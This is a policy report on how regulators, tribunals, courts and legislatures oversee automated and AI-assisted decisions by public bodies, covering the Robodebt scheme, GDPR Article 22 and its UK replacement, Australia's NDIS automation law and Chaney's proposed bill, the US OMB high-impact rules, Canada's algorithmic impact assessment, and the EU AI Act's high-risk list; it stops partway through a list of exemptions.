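# Oversight of AI Tools Used by Public Bodies: What Regulators, Courts and Tribunals Can Do, and Who Is Responsible

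## How public bodies use AI and who oversees them

Public bodies are the government departments, agencies, local authorities and other organisations that exercise public powers. They decide who receives a pension, how much tax a person owes, which asylum claims succeed and whom to investigate for fraud. Software now plays some part in many of these decisions, such as calculating an amount, scoring a case, finding a document or writing a letter. People often call all such software "AI", although some of it is ordinary programming of a kind that has existed for decades and some is a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Oversight includes the rules and checks that apply before an agency uses a tool, and the work of the tribunals, courts, ombudsmen, auditors and regulators that examine the results afterwards.

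### What the tools do

Rule-based calculation is the oldest use. Programmers turn the rules of a statute into code, an official or an applicant enters the facts, and the software returns an amount or a yes or no. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a news report on an October 2025 review by Australia's information commissioner, says that one regulatory agency calculates fees this way in its online portal. The agency had told the public that it does not use AI without human oversight. That may well be true, since few people would call a fee calculator AI. The commissioner's office has asked agencies to disclose every kind of automation, "from simple calculators to machine learning".

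Written rules have the advantage that anyone with access can read them, but reading them does not settle whether they are fair. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women who have taken maternity leave. They also point out that thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow.

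Risk scoring helps an agency choose which cases to look at. The software compares each case with patterns in past data and gives it a score, and staff start with the highest scores. Karanicolas, a lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in 2024 that the United States Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, both use AI to look for signs of wrongdoing. A high score is only a reason to investigate, but an investigation is itself a burden. An agency that investigates only high-scoring cases will also find errors only in those cases, and may take this as proof that the scores work.

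Other tools search and summarise files. Patent examiners in the United States use AI-based programs to research applications, and Karanicolas thought the Federal Communications Commission was probably using AI to process public comments. If a search misses an earlier patent, or a summary leaves out a fact, the official who relies on it cannot tell from the output alone.

Drafting text is the newest of the four uses. English councils, including Swindon, have used Magic Notes, which records a social worker's meeting with a client and drafts the notes and letters that follow. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, a progress report from the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, records that by 2024 the UK government had published guidance for its departments on buying and using generative AI. The official signs the text, so a reader of the file may not be able to tell which sentences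 the official wrote.

Rystrøm and colleagues sort tools by how they work rather than by what they are for. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn from data, and an expert can read what they have learned. Black-box systems also learn from data, but not in a form an expert can read. General-purpose systems, especially language models, can do many different tasks, and agentic systems carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In their review of recent, highly cited research on AI in government, 41% of the papers drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support. An agency may therefore learn little about a language model from a finding about a black-box risk score. The oversight measures, however, are largely the same for all five types. A tribunal can cancel a wrong debt whether a formula or a neural network produced it, though the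 formula is usually much easier to check.

### Automated and AI-assisted decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes without meaningful human involvement, such as a decision made by the fee portal. An AI-assisted decision is one that an official makes after receiving a score, recommendation, summary or draft from a computer system, as when a patent examiner searches with an AI program.

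Legal limits on automation often depend on whether software replaces a human decision or only aids it, a distinction that is harder to apply than it looks. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts software as automated decision-making if it replaces a government decision, but not if it aids human decision-making without "effectively" replacing it. Because of the word "effectively", an official's signature at the end of the process does not settle whether a decision was automated.

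Suppose an official receives 1,000 recommendations from an AI tool in a month and changes two of them. Formally, the official has made 1,000 decisions. The low number of changes may mean that the tool is very accurate and the official checked every case with care. It may also mean that the official clicks "accept" because the queue is long and the tool is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation bias. To distinguish between these explanations, an agency needs to know how long the official spends on each case, whether the official sees the underlying evidence or only the score, and what happens when the tool is wrong. The agency could measure how often staff catch errors by adding cases with known errors to the queue.

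The official also needs an override, meaning the legal and practical power to replace the tool's output with another result. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a human assessor in Australian aged care enters the data but cannot change the program's output.

Some researchers prefer a scale to a two-way split, and ask whether a system suggests a judgement, takes over part of it or supersedes it. Rystrøm and colleagues object that this groups very different systems together, since a system that "suggests" could produce a single number or several paragraphs of text. An official can ignore a number more easily than several paragraphs of plausible reasoning that are ready to sign.

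### Who can do what

A disputed decision about a benefit may meet nine actors, in roughly the order of the table. Names and exact powers differ between countries.

| Actor | Power |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the rules for the benefit and can permit or forbid a computer to apply them |
| Agency | Chooses the tool, can refuse to buy it or switch it off, and answers in law for the decision |
| Vendor | Develops or supplies the tool and often controls the information about how it works, but holds no public power |
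| Human reviewer | Checks the output inside the agency and, with an override, can replace it |
| Tribunal | Decides the case afresh and can replace the agency's decision with its own |
| Court | Can quash an unlawful decision, which usually sends the matter back to the agency |
| Ombudsman | Investigates complaints and poor administration, and recommends a remedy |
| Auditor | Examines how the agency spends money and runs its programmes, and reports to the legislature |
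| Regulator | Enforces a particular body of law, such as data protection, and in some cases can fine |

The regulators in the last row are a mixed group. When the Committee on Standards in Public Life surveyed UK regulators in 2023, most that replied said they did not regulate AI as such, and almost all relied on soft powers such as codes of conduct and statements of what they expect.

Tribunals and courts both hear people's complaints against the state and can undo decisions, but they ask different questions. In merits review, a tribunal asks what the right decision would be. Carney describes how this works for social security in Australia. The claimant first asks for an internal review by an agency officer and can then apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal for free. The tribunal stands "in the shoes of" the original decision-maker, looks again at the facts, the law and any discretion,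 and makes the "correct or preferable" decision. It follows government policy unless there are strong reasons not to in the particular case. If the agency demands A$5,000 but the payslips show an overpayment of A$200, the tribunal can set the debt at A$200.

In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful, meaning that the agency had the power to make it, followed a fair procedure and had evidence capable of supporting it. If the court finds a fault, it will normally quash the decision and leave the agency to decide again, and the agency may lawfully reach the same result. For a single claimant, this is often the slower and less useful route. Its advantage is that a ruling that a method is unlawful undermines every other decision based on it.

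Countries rely on these routes to different degrees. Carney contrasts the United States, where agencies hold open hearings before making certain rules, with Australia, which relies most heavily on merits review. In his account, automated welfare systems have posed difficulties for preventive rules, tribunals and courts in one country or another.

### Robodebt

The case that did most to shape this debate is an Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which used simple software. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The scheme relied on income averaging, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that this method neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

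Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for much longer periods. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, and the calculation shows a debt she does not owe. People in her position had to prove the department wrong, often with payslips several years old.

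Officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the person's income had been steady. The scheme dropped those conditions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the warnings that officials had beforehand. In a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff reached by hand. In the same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the way Human Services assessed income would not change.

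Automation greatly increased the scale of the error. Staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and the new system raised about 20,000 a week. Carney, citing the commission's report, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, which left the government to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net cost of about A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

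Nearly every actor in the table had some chance to stop this. For a time, the agency had no effective human reviewer. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase that began in 2016. The department later brought in many staff because the online system had failed and people needed someone to call, but averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts between 2017 and 2020. The added staff were working with an unlawful method, and checking individual cases could not make it lawful.

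Tribunal members ruled against averaged debts as early as March 2017. Carney, who is not a neutral witness because he decided one such case as a tribunal member, argues that the government chose not to appeal these rulings to keep them from public knowledge. Claimants who won had their own debts corrected, but the scheme continued. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the debts reached external review.

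The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the Robodebt scheme in 2017 and again from 2018. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the office during the 2017 investigation, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. The Ombudsman's draft report in early 2019 included a section on the scheme's legality. He removed it after the head of the Department of Human Services pressed him to and assured him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

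Judicial review eventually ended the scheme. Two women with Robodebt debts, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, applied to the Federal Court in February and June 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days, and the royal commission found that in both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on averaging that left the government with no arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and on 27 November the court held Amato's debt unlawful. A class action followed, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

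The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and made two recommendations about automation in general. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. Departments would explain in plain language on their websites that they use automation and how it works, and would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use (recommendation 17.2).

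In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. These two had asked it to "consider" a legal framework and an audit agency, and iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it undertook to "consider" them. The Attorney-General's Department has since been working on a whole-of-government framework. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported in 2026 that there was still no commitment to introduce safeguards, and that Chaney had put a private member's bill to parliament to enact both recommendations.

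## Which decisions the law lets a machine make or influence

The single framework that the royal commission proposed is one of several ways to control automation by law. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Australia's Parliament has mostly worked statute by statute, allowing particular agencies to have a computer make particular decisions. A general statute would set the same rules for every agency. Members of the Australian and UK parliaments have each proposed one, but neither parliament has passed one.

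### Limits on solely automated decisions

In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone, and the EU extended the idea to other decisions in 1995. Since May 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) explains that the rule applies only to a decision about a person that rests "solely on automated processing" and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit counts as a legal effect.

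Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement has to be meaningful and "not a token review". If an official approves every score without looking at the case, Article 22 still applies. The authorities also treated the article as a prohibition, so an agency needs a lawful exception before it starts, whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission has since tried to change that reading.

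An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the automation. Public bodies will usually need such a law, because a person who depends on a benefit cannot freely refuse consent. The law must include suitable safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the GDPR gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and decisions about disability and sickness benefits will often have to meet that condition.

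An organisation does not necessarily avoid Article 22 by having one body produce a score and another make the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when they accepted or refused loans. The court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have replied that it decided nothing, while the bank could not have explained how the score was produced. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores benefit claims for an agency may be making automated decisions. It is less clear how far the ruling applies when an agency scores claims itself and passes the results to its own staff, or how heavily an official must rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

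The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not reach back to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on the change: "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency may now automate a significant decision without first finding an exception, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. In return, it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. According to Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, these include the right to:

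- receive information about the decision
- make representations
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision.

None of the four rights applies once an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Huq argues that ordinary public law fills some of the gap, because the authority remains responsible for the decision and must inform itself properly before it relies on a tool. The claimant would normally have to go to court to enforce that duty, whereas the Article 22C rights apply as soon as the agency has decided.

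Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2023) records the case of three UK drivers whom Uber dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber's staff had played some part, but a court found that this was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and the drivers won. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions about job applicants without recognising it. A welfare agency could easily make the same mistake, and it has an incentive to, because it has fewer legal duties to people if its staff's involvement counts as meaningful.

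Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations on which decisions the safeguards cover. When the Act was a bill, the campaign group Open Rights Group objected in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* that a minister could exempt automated systems, however risky, from the safeguards.

### Permission in a particular statute

Australia has no equivalent of Article 22, and its legislation on automation addresses a different problem. Statutes usually give a power to a named office-holder, such as the chief executive of an agency. If a program issues a refusal that no person considered, a court may doubt whether anyone has used the power. Parliament has therefore passed provisions that treat a computer's output as the office-holder's decision. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, put the number of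 these provisions at 46 by 2024. They describe them as ad hoc, and many contain no safeguards.

The broadest so far concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds care and equipment for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). Some of its amendments have not yet commenced, so they are missing from the latest version of the main Act, dated 1 October, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2013).

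The new law lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to make decisions under listed sections of the main Act. These decisions may include "evaluative determinations", meaning exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone has met a requirement.

In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government argues that the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day and could not do so by hand. It also argues that much of what the law calls evaluative is not a matter of opinion. For example, the agency can pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that the right person made it, in the right form and in time. Although being satisfied is a state of mind, a program can do as well as an official at comparing two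 dates to check whether a claim was made in time.

Before automating a determination of this kind, the chief executive must write a standard operating procedure, which works like a decision tree. It lists circumstances, any one of which always leads to a yes or always leads to a no, and any other case goes to a human. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to establish. For example, a program could approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

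The agency must publish each proposed procedure seven days before the chief executive makes the procedure. Where the law already requires a person to be notified of a decision, the notice must state that a program made it. The agency must also report each year on the kinds of automated decisions the chief executive found to be wrong. The program's decision is legally the chief executive's, so a person can seek merits review of it if they could have sought merits review of the same decision made by a human.

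Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and two colleagues from the University of Technology Sydney made the main case against these provisions in a submission to a Senate committee in May 2026. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers exercise discretion, and they used two hypothetical rules to explain the danger. If a benefit goes to everyone on a database of citizens, a computer can check the database. If it goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone has to judge how likely poverty is, and a program with fixed categories will miss people whose circumstances are unusual. A more sophisticated AI system would rely on patterns in past cases, but they thought such patterns were rarely a good guide to one person's situation.

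Their other objections concern who holds the power:

- The minister can add further sections of the Act to the list. If a section involves evaluation, the minister needs only to be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Parliament can disallow the minister's instrument, but it cannot disallow the chief executive's operating procedures.
- Only the chief executive can substitute a new decision for a program's wrong one, and the chief executive cannot delegate this power. An official who spots a mistake therefore cannot correct it under this power, and requests may pile up in one office. Nothing obliges the chief executive to consider them.
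- Every example of automation in the government's original memorandum, on the submission's count, was the rejection of a claim, where a mistake does the most harm. The revised version adds the equipment example, which is an approval.

The government has the better argument for decisions about the date of a claim, but the objection is much stronger for decisions about what support a person needs. The government left the sections on its new system of support plans off the list because it had not settled how the process would work, but the minister can add them later without a new Act. The list already includes all of section 33, which governs the contents of existing plans, although the memorandum mentions only one use for it, sorting supports into groups.

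The safeguards are also weaker than they first appear. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps, such as testing a program or getting legal advice, to ensure that it does only what the law allows. But the program's decisions are not invalid merely because the chief executive failed to take those steps, or because people were not told that a program decided. The government argues that one lapse could otherwise put thousands of daily payments in doubt. It points out that people can still seek judicial review, but they would have to find some other legal fault in the decision.

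Parliament made few changes in response. On 1 July, the House of Representatives added the seven days' notice and an independent review of the whole package in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's amendments of 18 August, none of which concerns automation.

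### A general statute

Kate Chaney MP introduced her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she describes it as one standard for the whole of government, with human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a "fast, genuine right to review". She based the Bill on a more detailed policy paper from March.

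The rules proposed in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) would apply much more widely than Article 22. They would cover any decision "made or materially influenced by an automated process", whether the process uses AI or fixed rules. The federal government's current policy on responsible AI binds agencies only when a tool counts as AI, so it would not have covered the simple software behind Robodebt.

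Under Chaney's proposal, agencies would publish a register of their systems and explain how each one works. They would tell people when automation had played a part in a decision and give reasons in plain English. For high-risk decisions, such as cancelling a welfare payment, a human would also have to check the result and be able to change it, and the person affected could ask for a quick internal review and then an external one. Chaney wants the external reviewer to be able to remake the decision by hand. Without that power, she warns, a tribunal may only be able to tell the agency to assess the person again and put the new answers through the same program. A body independent of government, such as the Ombudsman, would check that agencies complied.

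A broad test such as "materially influenced" has its own problems, and it is not much easier to apply than "meaningful". A fraud score plainly influences the official who sees it, but it is less clear that a search tool or a summary of a long file does. The paper's examples of automation include calculating a rebate after a visit to the doctor, and few people would want an official to check each of those calculations. Chaney accepts that many reviews could burden agencies and that some low-risk uses may not need review rights. A lot would then depend on who decides which uses are high-risk, and an agency that classifies its own tools will be tempted to understate their risk.

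An independent member's bill has little chance of passing without government votes, and the government is working on its own framework. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, six ministers (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) promised in *AI Consumer safety priorities* a framework to "better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal agencies" and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. They did not say what the framework would contain or when it would be ready, and they did not commit to legislation. Kate Chaney MP replied in *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) that the framework must be mandatory.

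Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar law in the UK. His *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* would require public authorities to complete impact assessments and adopt transparency standards for their systems.

### One risk score under each law

Suppose a disability agency uses a program that scores every claim for fraud risk. A woman claims for a carer's hours, and the program gives her claim 87 out of 100. An official sees the score, rejects the claim and signs the letter. The official may have read the invoices, telephoned the carer and been ready to pay. Or the official may have spent 20 seconds on the case and may reject every claim scoring above 80.

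| Law | The official examines the claim | The official only approves the score |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Article 22 does not normally apply | The agency has broken the prohibition unless an exception applies, most likely a law that authorises the automation and protects the claimant |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | The four safeguards do not apply | The agency may automate, within tighter limits if it uses health data, but must provide the four safeguards |
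| Australia: 2026 disability law | The agency needs no permission, and the new safeguards do not apply | Probably the same, if the agency treats the score as assistance |
| Australia: Chaney's proposal (not law) | The claimant gets notice and reasons and, if the use is high-risk, a right to review | The same, and in a high-risk case the agency has also failed to provide a proper human check |

European law protects the woman most when the official's involvement is a sham, but she cannot tell from her letter whether it was. To show that Article 22 applies, she or a regulator would need the agency's records of how its officials handle scored claims. In the EU, she can also argue from SCHUFA that even if the official did some work, the score may count as the decision if the official drew strongly on it. UK courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

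Chaney's proposal avoids much of this difficulty. The score influenced the decision in both cases, so the woman would receive notice and reasons without having to prove how carefully the official worked.

Under the Australian disability law, what the agency must do depends largely on how it describes its program. The government's memorandum gives "recommending an outcome" as an example of assistance, for which an agency generally needs no permission. But elsewhere it treats a recommendation to an official as a part of a decision that the chief executive can formally automate. If the agency describes its program as assistance, it does not have to tell the woman about the score or include the program's mistakes in its annual report.

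The NDIS agency plans to use an assessment tool called I-CAN to help set people's support budgets. A spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. But under the plans announced in 2025, those assessors could not amend the budget that the tool produced, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Brennan and colleagues replied that a human makes a system less automated only if that human has real power over the outcome.

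If the agency instead wanted the program to reject the woman's claim by itself, the agency would have to fit the score into a standard operating procedure. A program can easily establish that 87 is more than 80, but a court might not accept the score as an objective circumstance, because it is a prediction about her. The memorandum's examples are facts such as prices and dates.

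## Classifying and assessing a tool before it is used

A law may permit a tool even if no one has checked that it works. The United States, Canada and the EU therefore require an impact assessment, a documented study of what a tool may do to the people it affects, before an agency uses certain tools. All three first classify tools by risk and reserve most duties for the riskier ones. The agency or its vendor usually does the classifying, and the result often depends on whether the tool makes the decision or only assists, as with the fraud score above.

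### High-impact AI in the United States

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21, replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. It calls AI "high-impact" if an agency relies on what the tool produces as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and the result has legal, binding or otherwise important consequences for any of the following:

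- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information.

A tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the agency's action. They include deciding claims for federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek entry, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a tool with a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief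 AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must normally publish a summary of each such determination and its justification.

Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the memorandum, however much harm it could do. These duties would therefore not have applied to Robodebt's averaging. The memorandum also excludes national security systems.

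For a high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor withholds the code or the model, the agency can send the tool queries and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results.
- Complete an impact assessment, and update it as the tool or its use changes.
- Monitor the tool in use for worse performance, security problems and possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law.
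- Train the staff who operate the tool, and assess whether they can interpret its output.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

The impact assessment has to compare the tool's expected benefit with the existing process, describe the data, and set out the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. It also covers costs and the schedule for reassessment. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, the 2025 memorandum no longer explicitly requires agencies to check whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups, as the Biden administration's version did.

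Someone inside the agency who took no part in developing the tool must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs. The reviewer cannot veto the tool, and no outside body has to approve it. OMB wants agencies to place the power to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally with someone who answers for the results of the programme. That official knows the work best but also has the most to gain from using the tool.

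An agency can use a high-impact tool without following all seven practices in two cases. The first is a pilot that is limited in scale and duration, is certified by the chief AI officer and, where possible, lets people choose whether to take part. The agency must still apply the practices to the pilot "where practicable". The second is a waiver. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary.

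Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026. If a high-impact use still did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. OMB can ask an agency for evidence, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A person who loses a benefit because of an untested tool would need another legal ground to challenge the decision.

### Canada's questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies when a federal department uses a system to make, or help an official make, a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that only give the official a score or a summary, and pilots whose output affects real people.

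The directive also covers rule-based software if it replaces or assists judgement. It excludes simple calculations and rules that follow directly from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. It would probably have covered Robodebt, because the Australian statute did not prescribe income averaging and an official would otherwise have had to judge what a person earned in each fortnight.

The directive still has gaps. It covers about 97 institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It also leaves out systems built or bought before April 2020 unless the department has since changed them significantly. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

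The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Mitigation means measures such as consulting the people affected, checking the data for bias and keeping an audit trail. A department answers the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again just before launch to confirm that the answers fit the system it built. It must publish the final result.

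The risk points make up the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62 of the 77, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

> Current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80%
>
> Current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more

The level then determines the department's duties. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. The approvals and the rules on human involvement in the table come from the draft of those amendments, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The numbers of experts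 come from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Score | Experts who review it before launch | Final decision | Who approves its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may make it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may make it | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A human must make it | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
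| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must make it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department builds a machine-learning tool that reads applications for a disability benefit and advises an officer whether to approve or refuse them. The tool uses medical records, the applicants are often in poor health, and a wrong refusal could leave someone without income for months. The scores here are invented, but the maximums are real.

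| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 33 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

The department has earned 55 mitigation points, or 71%, so it gets no deduction. The tool's score is 96 out of 169, about 57%, which puts it at Level III. An officer must make the final decision on every application. At least one outside expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The department must also analyse how the tool may affect different groups, give staff recurring training that covers how the system works, and tell applicants that a system assists with decisions. It must give anyone refused an explanation that covers the main factors behind the tool's output and how the officer used it. The deputy head then approves the launch.

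Suppose the department consults more widely, improves its records and earns seven more mitigation points. It now has 62, just over 80%, so the tool's score falls to 81.6, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. The tool still needs a peer review and must still explain refusals, but an assistant deputy minister can approve it and it may refuse applications by itself. The extra measures may well be useful, but they do not make a wrong refusal any less serious for the applicant. The deduction can move any tool with a raw score between about 87 and 100 from Level III to Level II, and any tool with a raw score between about 129 and 150 from Level IV to Level III.

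The instructions also create an incentive not to look for problems. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, it may therefore score lower than a department that looked for a problem and found one.

Peer review should catch some of this, since the reviewer's first task is to check the answers and confirm the level. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work, and a review may take one to three months. But a tool at Level I, the lowest level, gets no peer review, so an error that puts a tool there is the least likely to be found. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps sort employment insurance work show a raw score of 30 and Level I. Under the rules at the time, the department needed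 no peer review and did not have to notify claimants. The 2024 draft would require a notice even at Level I.

An outsider may also learn fairly little from a published assessment. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the tool that Canada's immigration department uses to triage visa applications. It found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the tool's assessment asked for a long written explanation. The rest mostly offered fixed answers, with little room to describe how officers used the tool or whom it affected.

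If the reviewer finds errors in the answers, the review should stop until the department has dealt with them. The final report goes to the assistant deputy minister before launch, but the department can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The penalties for ignoring the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* are vague. The 2023 version allowed the Treasury Board to respond with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 draft removed that section and instead assigned Canada's chief information officer to monitor departments and recommend improvements.

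### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly through a list of particular uses in Annex III. These uses fall into eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. One is a public authority's use of AI to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

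This clearly covers the Canadian-style tool that recommends refusing a disability benefit. It is less clear whether it covers a fraud score that only selects claims for a later check, because that score does not itself evaluate eligibility. As in the United States, the definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

A system on the list still escapes if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act allows this in four situations:

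- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
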